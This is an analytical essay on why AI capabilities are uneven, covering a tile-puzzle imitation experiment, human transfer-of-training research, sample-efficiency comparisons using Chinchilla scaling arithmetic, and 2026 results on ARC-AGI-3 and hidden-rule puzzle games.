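Bhatia generated a million random starting boards, solved each one with a conventional program, the "teacher", and trained the model to predict the teacher's moves. The puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards, and the model had seen about one in ten million of them, so memorising could have helped it little. It solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 test boards it played exactly the teacher's moves.

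Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves, tried to slide a tile that couldn't move, and lost. It did the same on a board that was already solved, where the right response was to end the game at once. It gave its initial mistakes a probability of more than 97%.

The cause was the random choice of training boards. Only about one board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would probably include none. Nearly all the model's practice therefore began from well-scrambled boards. Bhatia plotted the model's accuracy against the number of moves needed. Accuracy was close to perfect where training boards were plentiful and fell sharply on the easy boards, where they were rare.

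However, every solution the teacher wrote passes through a board one move from solved, so the model had predicted the final move a million times. It had always done so at the end of a long list of moves, never straight after the symbols that describe a starting board. It failed when a situation it had practised came in a different form, much as He and colleagues' model struggled with a familiar search-tree task presented as clinic appointments.

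This supports the fourth prediction. The model fails boards that a six-year-old could solve, but its pattern of failures makes sense given how often each kind of board appeared in training. The result also shows that practice in a domain is not enough, because the gap lay within the one task the model had trained on. Its performance depended on the distribution of boards in that training.

It is less clear how far this applies to commercial systems, which have much more varied training and can check their work by running code. Bhatia's model also learned only by imitation. RL could have penalised it for illegal moves, but only if training had included easy boards that it failed on.

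### Other causes of the gaps

Several features of language models could produce gaps without any shortage of practice. One is that models receive text as tokens rather than letters. A word such as "strawberry" may arrive as two or three tokens, so asking how many times a letter occurs is like asking someone to count the strokes in a character they have only heard spoken. Mollick's interviewer remarks that models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad before OpenAI could announce that ChatGPT correctly counted the three Rs in "strawberry". Typing the letters with spaces between them tests whether tokens are to blame. If the model then counts correctly, its earlier error came from the form of the input rather than a lack of skill.

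Poor vision is harder to separate from lack of practice as a cause of failure. Models misread clocks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the average person on visual puzzles. A researcher could describe the angles of a clock's hands to a model in words. If the model then told the time correctly, its problem would be with seeing rather than with clocks. But weak vision may also come from a lack of practice, since Dwarkesh Patel points out that pretraining contains much less good visual data than text.

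Limits on what a model can keep in view are the clearest evidence against the view that missing practice explains every gap. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when software preserved its earlier reasoning, and practice can't explain the improvement because the model's weights were the same. Morris and colleagues accordingly suggest measuring jaggedness for whole systems, including their tools, as well as for models alone. Some apparent gaps in models' abilities will turn out to be caused by the software around them.

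Many of models' failures at work could come from missing information. An employee knows who the client is and what the boss disliked last time, but a model usually lacks this information. Fable built Mollick a website about a famously hard poetry course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, a fifteen-week course with tests, and Mollick wonders whether the cause was the model's poor taste or his own poor specification. The specification wasn't obviously at fault, because he had asked for something fun and engaging that didn't punish the reader. Once he complained, each fix took minutes. Fable could therefore do better work but didn't detect the problem itself.

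The last alternative is that models look uneven because we compare them with people. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness an inherently anthropocentric concept, since people are uneven too and a model counts as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match theirs. On this view, a task seems easy because evolution and childhood have prepared us for it. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, doubts that this explains much, because AI has steadily caught up at recognising faces, producing language and reasoning about other minds, all of which our ancestors needed. Coey suggests that AI might one day repeat Einstein's discoveries of 1905 and still be worse than the best human at selling business software.

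The yardstick explanation and the practice account are compatible. How hard a task is for people depends on what they have practised, over a lifetime or through evolution, and how hard it is for a model depends on its training. Bhatia's puzzle rules out most of the other causes, because each tile was a single token, the board was not an image, the solutions were short and no information was hidden. Uneven practice was enough to produce a jagged profile there, but it may not be the main cause in a system that also has to handle images, long documents and vague instructions.

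### When practice differs from the real task

Practice can also fail because it doesn't resemble the work closely enough. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap, and *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) extends the idea to office jobs.

The robotics company Figure taught a robot to walk in a simulator, collecting what it called years' worth of demonstrations in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because a hammer, unlike the floor, shifts as the robot uses it. The simulator has to get every force and bit of friction right, and even a slight error may teach the robot a grip that works only in the simulator. People can demonstrate the task instead, or a clumsy robot can learn on the job, but both are slow and expensive.

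Lee argues that Go, programming and mathematics are like walking, in that practice closely matches the real task. The rules of Go are the same in practice and in a real match, Python runs the same way in training as in an office, and a proof that Lean accepts will probably satisfy mathematicians. Most professional work involves other people, who are almost impossible to simulate, so Lee does not expect large disruption to other professions in 2027 or 2028.

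Lee's argument adds a fourth condition to Karpathy's three: practice must behave like the real task. Practice with a simulated judge may not meet it. The argument also suggests a ranking of the sciences by how exposed they are to AI. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* places fields on a scale from deductive to inductive and notes that theoretical computer science, which is entirely deductive, fell to AI soon after mathematics. Physics is less exposed because experiments decide between theories, and no simulator can replace an experiment whose result nobody knows.

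Lee may be too pessimistic about simulating people. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human conversation, so they can play a customer or an opposing lawyer much better than a physics engine can model a half-full glass of wine. Whether they play the part well enough has to be tested. The limited impact Lee sees on law and architecture is also weak evidence that models lack ability in those fields, since firms can be slow to adopt a tool that works.

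### What uneven ability is worth

Tasks that are easy to grade are also the easiest to turn into tests, so average scores may overstate how well models do ordinary work. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) models this problem in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, where a benchmark and an organisation weight tasks differently. The organisation's losses exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks it does most are those the system handles worst.

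In an invented example, a benchmark gives equal weight to four kinds of task. A model fails 2% of the time on each of the first three and 34% of the time on the fourth, for an average of 10%. At a firm where the fourth kind makes up 70% of tasks, the model would fail on 24.4% of all tasks. At a firm where it makes up 10%, the model would fail on only 5.2%. If the model had failed 10% of the time on every kind, both firms would have seen a 10% failure rate. Gans concludes that providers should publish scores for each category of task so that buyers can apply their own weights.

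Uneven abilities can be an advantage if people and AI can divide the work. Coey treats output as the product of the quality of each step. If a person scores 0.5 on each of two steps, the output is 0.25. An AI system that scores 0.9 on one step and 0.1 on the other produces 0.09 alone. If each step goes to whichever does it better, the output is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. But some jobs are hard to divide into separate steps, and a worker who can't tell which steps the AI will get wrong has to check all of them.

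### Will the gaps close?

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who helped bring the term into policy debate in 2025, expects jaggedness to last, and so do Morris and colleagues. One reason they give is that RL on tasks with checkable answers may sharpen the peaks by optimising for specific goals. Lee's argument also supports this view, because better models don't make people any easier to simulate. Morris and colleagues also give the opposing argument, that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning and remove its remaining deficits.

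Forecasts about particular gaps have not held up well. In January 2026, Epoch AI interviewed the mathematician Daniel Litt under a headline saying that AI's mathematical abilities could stay jagged for a long time. Litt put models at roughly the level of a contest problem. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* points out that this estimate was obsolete by May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a Paul Erdős conjecture from 1946. The forecast of jaggedness has held up better. Models now prove theorems that Litt's comparison would have ruled out, but they still have no record of choosing good theorems to prove.

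Mollick likewise finds that the jaggedness of Fable 5.2 no longer consists of simple errors or invented facts, which makes it harder to describe. Models are closing old gaps while also improving at what they do best, so the difference between their best and worst work can grow even as the worst improves. Coey believed in May that it was growing. People who judge AI by its worst performance see slow progress and think of themselves as cautious, but if models' abilities stay this uneven, a model whose worst work is as good as a person's will be far better than people at nearly everything else.

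## Do people need less practice, and do their skills transfer further?

Critics who call a model narrow are usually comparing it with people. People often take up new work, but this could be because their existing skills carry over or because they learn quickly. Psychologists have tested for carry-over for more than a century and have mostly found little.

### What practice does for people

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, gave people the same kind of before-and-after test that researchers now give models. The tasks involved marking certain words on printed pages, such as every verb or every word containing both an *e* and an *s*.

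After one person practised marking English verbs for about 250 minutes, their time for a set of pages fell by 30%, from 617 seconds to 431. Their time for marking other parts of speech fell by only 4%, and their errors rose from 15 to 50. The transfer ratio for speed is therefore 4/30, or 0.13. Another person got 18% faster at verbs and 3% faster at other parts of speech, with fewer errors on both. Even the small gains on other parts of speech may not come from the practice. Eight people who took three of the tests twice, with no practice in between, were 5% to 14% faster the second time, though they missed more words.

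Transfer was clearest where the tasks overlapped. After five people practised spotting words containing *e* and *s*, the share of words they caught on similar pages rose by 19% for words with *s* and *p* and by 13% for words with *e* and *r*. Thorndike and Woodworth attributed this to "identical elements", the parts that two tasks have in common, such as looking for an *s* or moving the eyes along lines of a certain width. They called their experiments rough and warned readers not to take any one person's record too seriously.

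Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, showed a master, a good amateur and a beginner a chess position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and playing strength made no difference. In later experiments, strong players kept a small advantage even on random boards.

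Chase and Simon's explanation is that everyone can hold only about five items in short-term memory, but a master sees four or five pieces in a familiar arrangement as one item. The master learned many of these arrangements through practice, but knowing them would not help anyone remember a shopping list.

Chess players nonetheless score about half a standard deviation higher than non-players on tests of mental ability. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) asked whether chess causes this or whether clever people are more likely to take it up. They pooled experiments in which children learned chess or music, or trained their working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time), and then took tests of other abilities and school subjects. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.34 would place an average child above about 63%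 of the untrained group.

| Training | All studies | Compared with children who did nothing | Compared with children who did another activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | Not given | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Children who start a new activity may do better on tests because they are excited or expect to improve. When the comparison group also starts something new, this effect cancels out and most of the benefit disappears. Working-memory training still improved performance on other memory tasks (near transfer) by about 0.45 standard deviations, whichever comparison group the researchers used.

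Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, summarise an analysis of 14 meta-analyses with 21,968 participants, which also covered video games. The average far transfer was 0.12 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.00 when they kept only studies with an active comparison group and corrected for publication bias.

The finding on music is disputed. Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, found a benefit of about zero in the better-designed studies. *Near and far transfer* reanalysed their data and found a significant benefit. It argued that Sala and Gobet had excluded near-transfer results from some groups of studies but not others. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* extended the negative conclusion to athletes who do general mental training, but it relied partly on Sala and Gobet's pooled results, so it is not independent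 support.

Most of these experiments tested fairly short courses, and the children in them were presumably also going to school. They therefore provide little evidence about whether years of varied education build a general ability.

### Why weak transfer and fast learning are compatible

Suppose two eighteen-year-olds start driving lessons, and one has played chess for 3,000 hours. If chess doesn't transfer to driving, both will need about 20 hours. Transfer depends on how much practice at one task helps with another, while the speed of learning depends on how much practice at a task helps with that same task. A person can therefore learn a task quickly by practising it, even if that practice barely helps with other tasks.

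Both learners also bring skills they picked up while growing up, such as judging distances and guessing what a pedestrian will do. A transfer experiment can't detect what these skills contribute, because the comparison group has them too. Sala and Gobet's figures would look the same whether people owe their quick learning to their genes, their childhood or both.

The human evidence therefore supports Reed's premise that skill in a domain needs practice in that domain. It also means weak far transfer doesn't distinguish small language models from people. But Reed's conclusion depends on learners needing a lot of practice. If a learner needs only 20 hours, a developer can often provide that much practice.

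### How much data people and models use

In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compared the sample efficiency of people and models, meaning how much experience each needs to reach a given level of skill. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, for about 15 waking hours a day, meets roughly 200 million words by age 18. The strongest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) gives a similar gap, with 10 to 100 million words for young children and 1 to 10 trillion for many current models.

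Patel's other example is a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours. Even if we count 16 years of everyday physical experience as practice, Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. Sixteen years of waking life is about 90,000 hours, so this implies 90 million to 900 million hours of driving data. Patel doesn't explain where the 1,000 to 10,000 estimate comes from. The companies also need a car that can handle situations most drivers never face, so some of that data goes toward reliability that a teenager lacks.

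The language figures aren't directly comparable either, because a model's trillions of tokens also teach it chemistry, tax law and dozens of languages, which is more than any eighteen-year-old knows. A fairer comparison gives a model as much text as a child hears and tests it on something children learn. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) compares models trained on 100 million words or fewer and concludes that they don't consistently reach human level on any test of grammar. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) finds that children learn words faster as they hear more language, while language models don't speed up, even when trained on speech addressed to children. People therefore seem to learn more from the same input, but these results don't show whether the advantage is tenfold or a million-fold.

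Patel argues that models also learn new skills inefficiently after pretraining. For each skill, such as polishing Word documents, AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. During RL, a model may attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

### Evolution and the senses

One objection is that billions of years of evolution served as people's pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold the result. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the strongest models take up terabytes. The true figure is even smaller, about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of the genome's three billion letters is one of four and needs only two bits. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good learning goals, and that the brain's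 equivalent of weights develops during a lifetime.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, discussed the same objection with Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people a big head start in seeing, hearing and moving, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are much too recent for that, and people still learn them more efficiently than models do. This suggests to him that people have a better method of learning, as well as useful built-in knowledge.

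This argument is easy to overstate, because people may learn mathematics with older abilities such as language, planning and a sense of space. Still, a genome could hold a better method of learning, since the instructions for learning can be much shorter than everything learned. If it does, evolution explains part of the gap, but developers would still have to discover the method.

Another objection is that Patel's figure counts only words. Patel estimates that adding everything people see, hear and feel would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but replies that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. These cases are good evidence that no single sense is necessary, but weaker evidence that sensory experience as a whole doesn't matter, because a deaf person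 still sees, a blind person still hears, and both can touch and move things.

### Would a much larger model close the gap?

Larger models learn more from the same data. The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, and Patel estimates that the strongest models have around 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, perhaps a model 20 times as large would learn as efficiently as a person.

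Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, which a team at DeepMind published in 2022. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other terms are the cost of a model that is too small and the cost of too little data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, report the DeepMind team's exponents as α = 0.339 and β = 0.285. The saving from unlimited size follows in four steps:

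1. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations. For a fixed number of operations, the loss is lowest when α × A/Nᵅ = β × B/Dᵝ.
2. At that point the size term is β/α = 0.84 times the data term, so together they are 1.84 times the data term.
3. With unlimited weights, the size term disappears. The loss then stays the same if the data term grows to 1.84 times its old value.
4. The data term is proportional to 1/Dᵝ, so *D* can shrink by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.84^(1/0.285), or about 8.5.

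Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law and got α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which gives a 7.1-fold saving. With the original exponents, a model only 20 times as large, with as many parameters as the brain has synapses, would give a saving of about 4.5-fold. The table compares these savings with the size of the gap, assuming the model trains on 10 to 100 trillion tokens.

| What counts as a person's data | Person's total | Model's total divided by person's | The same with unlimited weights |
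|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 200 million | 50,000 to 500,000 | 6,000 to 60,000 |
| Words and senses | 10 to 100 billion | 100 to 10,000 | 12 to 1,200 |

Even under the assumptions most favourable to models, people come out more than ten times as efficient, though vision tokens and text tokens may not be equivalent.

The calculation uses the formula where it is least reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues left five training runs out of their main fit because the losses were unusually high, up to 70% above those of other runs that used similar computing power. These runs had the fewest tokens per weight, under 0.4, while the ideal is about 20. With unlimited weights the ratio falls to zero, so if losses are also unusually high there, the real saving would be smaller than 8.5.

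*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extrapolate beyond the runs used to fit it. The formula adds the effects of size and data, but in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) these effects don't appear fully separable. If extra weights make each token more useful, the saving could be larger than the formula predicts.

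The formula assumes that a model sees each token only once, but a developer who is short of text can repeat it. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models and found that repetition helps at first, then does harm because the model starts to memorise the text. Larger models reach that point sooner.

Better training methods can get more from the same data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) used 200 million tokens, about as many words as a person meets by adulthood. By combining repetition, larger models, averaging over several models and techniques that discourage memorising, it matched what its ordinary recipe would achieve with about five times as much data. On mathematical text the gain was 17.5 times. The Chinchilla law holds the training method fixed, so it doesn't rule out such improvements,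 but it does make it unlikely that size alone will close the gap.

Patel doesn't think the gap prevents AI from taking over common office tasks. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a company can train a model this way once and use it in billions of sessions. Another Dwarkesh Podcast essay sets out the optimists' view that what matters is how efficiently a model learns within a session, which has been improving. Inefficient training is a much bigger obstacle for tasks that have no training data, which Reed believes is most of them.

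### Two programming students

Sutskever's best-known illustration of the gap is a pair of students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for about 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the student who practised less would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the student with 10,000 hours, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem and then generate variations. He offers this as an explanation of why a model can excel on tests but introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix the first, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

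The comparison between the two students is a good reason to ask how much practice went into a score. Doing as well after 100 hours as someone else does after 10,000 is evidence of faster learning, which is what Chollet means by intelligence. But the comparison doesn't show that long practice makes anyone's skills narrower, since the student with 10,000 hours might have done just as well after 100.

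It also doesn't explain where the quicker student's ability comes from. When Patel asked what the AI equivalent of that student's earlier life would be, Sutskever said only that the student has "it", and that he had known someone like this at university. Sala and Gobet's results suggest that a short course in something else would not have produced that ability. Patel suggested that pretraining might work like the 10,000 hours of practice, except that developers don't have to create the examples because they are already in the text.

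### Is human intelligence general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people don't have general intelligence. We are good at what our ancestors needed to survive, it argues, and we feel general because we can't perceive what we are bad at. Its main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever. Carlsen has adapted to chess about as well as a person can, yet ordinary computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is not especially hard. The paper concludes that people are bad at chess and that Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest of us.

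Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They say the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

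This is true but proves less than it seems to. There are more than 10^315,000 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination of 20 yes-or-no inputs. Nearly all of them have no pattern, so no learner, human or machine, could work out the remaining answers from a few examples. Failing to learn them doesn't show that people lack generality over the problems anyone has reason to solve. The Carlsen example, too, concerns how good people can get in one domain, not how many domains they can learn, and a chess program can't learn to drive. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that people can adapt only to the tasks we evolved for, but people learn to play chess and write software, which nobody evolved to do.

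The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want to judge an AI system by how quickly it acquires new skills. They admit this is close to Chollet's definition, except that they refuse to call it general. Sutskever likewise says that humans are not "AGI", because they lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continuing to learn. He pictures a superintelligence as a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

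The practical disagreement is about whether one system should do everything. Goldfeder and colleagues think the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry, because different tasks compete for a model's capacity and can interfere with one another. The transfer experiments on small models only partly support this. Practising several domains in sequence could do damage, but practising them together mostly avoided it.

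## Can enough varied practice produce a general ability to learn new tasks?

People who learn quickly, like Sutskever's second student, bring years of varied experience to each new subject. AI companies hope to give a model something similar by training it on enough different tasks. In June 2026 an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast described this as the labs' main research bet. The idea is that a model trained with RL on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments should learn to plan, to recover from mistakes and to keep working on a vague assignment for weeks. It could then pick up an unpractised task within a single session, without anyone collecting training data for it.

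Optimists apply the same reasoning to experience on the job. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months to become useful. If a record of all six months fitted into a model's context (the material it can take into account at one time), the model might gain the same experience without changing its weights.

### Amodei's comparison with early language models

Amodei held a version of this view before most current methods existed. In 2017 he wrote a document listing seven things that determine how capable an AI system becomes, including the amount of computing, the amount of data, the breadth of the data and the length of training. He argued that clever techniques mattered little. He told Patel that he still believes this, and that it applies to RL as well as pretraining. He said that scores on mathematics contests and many other RL tasks rise by about the same amount each time the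 length of training is multiplied by the same factor.

That pattern shows that longer practice improves a model at what it practises, but the bet is about tasks it hasn't practised. For these, Amodei relies on the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, when training on a wider range of text gave the model a wider range of abilities. To support the same claim about RL, he would need a graph of scores on tasks left out of training against the number of kinds of task included, and he gave no such figures. He did say that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable results to tasks without them. He is still unsure whether this will go far enough, and worries that models could master all the checkable work but only part of the rest.

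Drawing on the views of Rich Sutton, a pioneer of RL, Patel objected that a system with the core of human learning would not need a specially built environment to learn Excel. Amodei replied that a model starts from random weights, so its training has to supply some of what evolution gave people. He places pretraining and RL between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, inefficient training doesn't matter much, but in-context learning has to do a lot of what people do over months, and whether it can is still disputed.

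### What XLand showed

DeepMind tested the idea on a large scale before language models could act as agents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the terrain, objects and goals. A goal combines simple relations, such as being near a purple cube while staying out of another player's sight. Each agent trained for about 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks from roughly 700,000 games, while another algorithm picked tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it.

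The researchers then tested the agents on games they had held back from training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agents scored on all but a handful of the generated test tasks, and those few were impossible even for a person. They often scored by moving things around until they happened to meet the goal. More importantly for the bet, their varied practice made further training more effective. With 30 more minutes of training, they adapted to some complex new games that an agent starting from scratch could not learn at all.

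The agents were tested only in XLand, though, where every game had the same controls, physics and small vocabulary of relations, and they received the goal as an input. DeepMind made the tasks less transparent in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) by hiding some of the rules, such as what happens when two objects touch, and giving the agent several trials to discover them. With its weights fixed, the agent adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people did. Varied practice had produced fast in-context learning, which is what the companies want from language models. But the new tasks still came from the generator that had produced the training tasks.

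DeepMind's more recent game-playing agent, SIMA 2, instead draws on the reasoning of Google's Gemini language model and can play some 3D games it did not train on, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. This history suggests that training on generated tasks prepares a model for the tasks the generator can produce, and that any broader ability has to come from elsewhere, such as pretraining on text. The best counterexample is the model that learned from artificial languages and could then predict ordinary text, but its skills were modest.

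### Ciphers, robots and hidden rules

In October 2026 AFP reported that general-purpose models were decoding historical ciphers. Few people can do this, and labs are unlikely to have made it a training priority, but the task is probably closer to training than it looks. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about codebreaking and a great deal of old correspondence. They can also write programs that try thousands of keys, and a correct key is easy to recognise because it produces readable text. Deciphering is therefore another task that a model can translate into code and check.

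The robot results allow a similar reading. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes with the simulated humanoid, and Playground suspects that labs had trained their models for robots by then. Anthropic reports, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that Fable 5.2 also beat most systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. If the bet is right, a general model should outdo the specialists in this way. Anthropic also says it never explicitly trained the model on some of the tasks. But a model can be new to a particular task, such as unscrewing a bottle cap, and still have had plenty of practice with other robot tasks, so the result could be near transfer.

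Controlled evidence has to come from smaller models. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzle games in which a player draws a path across a grid from start to goal. Hidden rules decide which paths count, and after each attempt the player sees which cells broke a rule and tries again. Ning and colleagues, most of whom work at Fleet AI, used RL to train Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on 22 of these games, then tested it on 17 private games with rules that were not in its training games. It solved 122 of 1,700 levels, up from 67 before training.

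They also gave the model four tests from outside the puzzle world, and its average score rose by 4.1 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.1 to 6.2:

| Test | What the model has to do | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| CipherBank | Decode messages in ciphers that the test's creators invented | 4.8 |
| WILT | Choose experiments that rule out wrong hypotheses | 2.3 |
| PhysGym | Find the law governing a physical system | 3.4 |
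| Failing to Falsify | Look for evidence against its own hypothesis | 6.1 |

Only the gains on the first two are clearly distinguishable from zero. But the ciphers and the grids share a method and very little subject matter, so this demonstrates far transfer better than most of the earlier experiments do. The demonstration is still small. Nobody trained a copy directly on ciphers, so there is no transfer ratio, and some of the gain could come from better habits in answering. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B did not improve even on the puzzles it practised. Twenty-two games is also far fewer than thousands of environments, so a modest result is only weak evidence against the bet that enough varied practice produces a general ability to learn new tasks.

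Another experiment by Ning and colleagues shows what varied practice would need to teach. They put the hidden rules of eight other games in the prompt. The score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 59.9 to 97.8 out of 100, so it could already play well and mainly struggled to work out the rules. Qwen3.8-27B rose only from 8.0 to 10.1, so it would also have needed to get better at playing. Experiments on small models may therefore be measuring a different obstacle from the one the strongest systems face.

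Some researchers say that the broad effect is already visible. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that RL already generalises in practice, though he gave no measurements. He was discussing the danger that models might become extremely good at everything people put into an environment and still not manage real work, which he thinks is unlikely. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, then starts to feel dumb after about a month as they run into the places where its judgement is weak.

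### Unfamiliar video games

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has never seen. According to NYU's summary, *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, game-playing programs succeed by specialising so heavily that changing the colours on the screen can defeat them. Language models seem to play some famous games well, but they often depend on software engineers wrote for that particular game. Togelius and colleagues regard programming as another game, with clear rules and quick feedback, that models have practised extensively.

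They compare AI systems with people by playing time. One curiosity-driven program needed about four million key presses, equivalent to 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while most people work out even completely new mechanics in under ten hours. They propose that an AI system should be able to win any of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on them, in about the time a person would need. Popular Science quotes them as saying that nobody is close to this or even seriously trying.

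The older evidence supported them. *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 540 levels from 118 simple games, and the model failed most of the levels. But the claim that language models almost certainly fail at new games was out of date within months, at least for small turn-based games. When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve every game and leading models scored 0.26%. The table gives later scores, using the same standard ARC Prize software for every company's model.

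| Reported in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, who also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with software that preserves its reasoning between moves.

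These percentages are not shares of games won. A solved level earns

(number of actions people needed ÷ number of actions the model needed)²,

with a cap slightly above 1, and an unsolved level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. A model that solves a level in 40 actions where people needed 20 gets only a quarter of the credit, so a low score can belong to a model that wins slowly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games to set the human figure, and it had expected efficiency to remain the dividing line even after models learned to win. In fact, ARC Prize found that once GPT-6 Astra understood how a game worked, it usually played about as economically as a person. At its highest reasoning setting, with its reasoning preserved, it used 52% fewer actions per level than the human median.

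### Had the models practised games like these?

A rise from under 1% to over 80% in nine months could mean that models became better at learning. It could also mean that developers trained them on this kind of puzzle, whose format had been public since March, or that the software around the models had limited their earlier performance.

Software explains part of the rise. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol playing with the same weights, but with its earlier reasoning retained and its old context summarised. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Their software has a model write its theory of the game as a program, test the program against everything that has happened so far, and then plan with it. Anyone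 can study the public games while building such software, so 99% on them is less impressive than a high score on the private ones. But the result suggests that models had some of the necessary ability months before it appeared in the standard scores.

The suspicion about targeted practice arose with Opus 5, whose score was nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and has not explained the gain. Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness and found a much smaller improvement over its predecessor. On a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought this was consistent with training on data from one genre of puzzle. Greg Kamradt, who helped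 to create ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated regression, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had also made broader, though smaller, gains.

The results that Ning and colleagues published in September allow a wider comparison:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard software | Witness, first five levels | Witness, all twenty levels |
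|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | About 20 | 36.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

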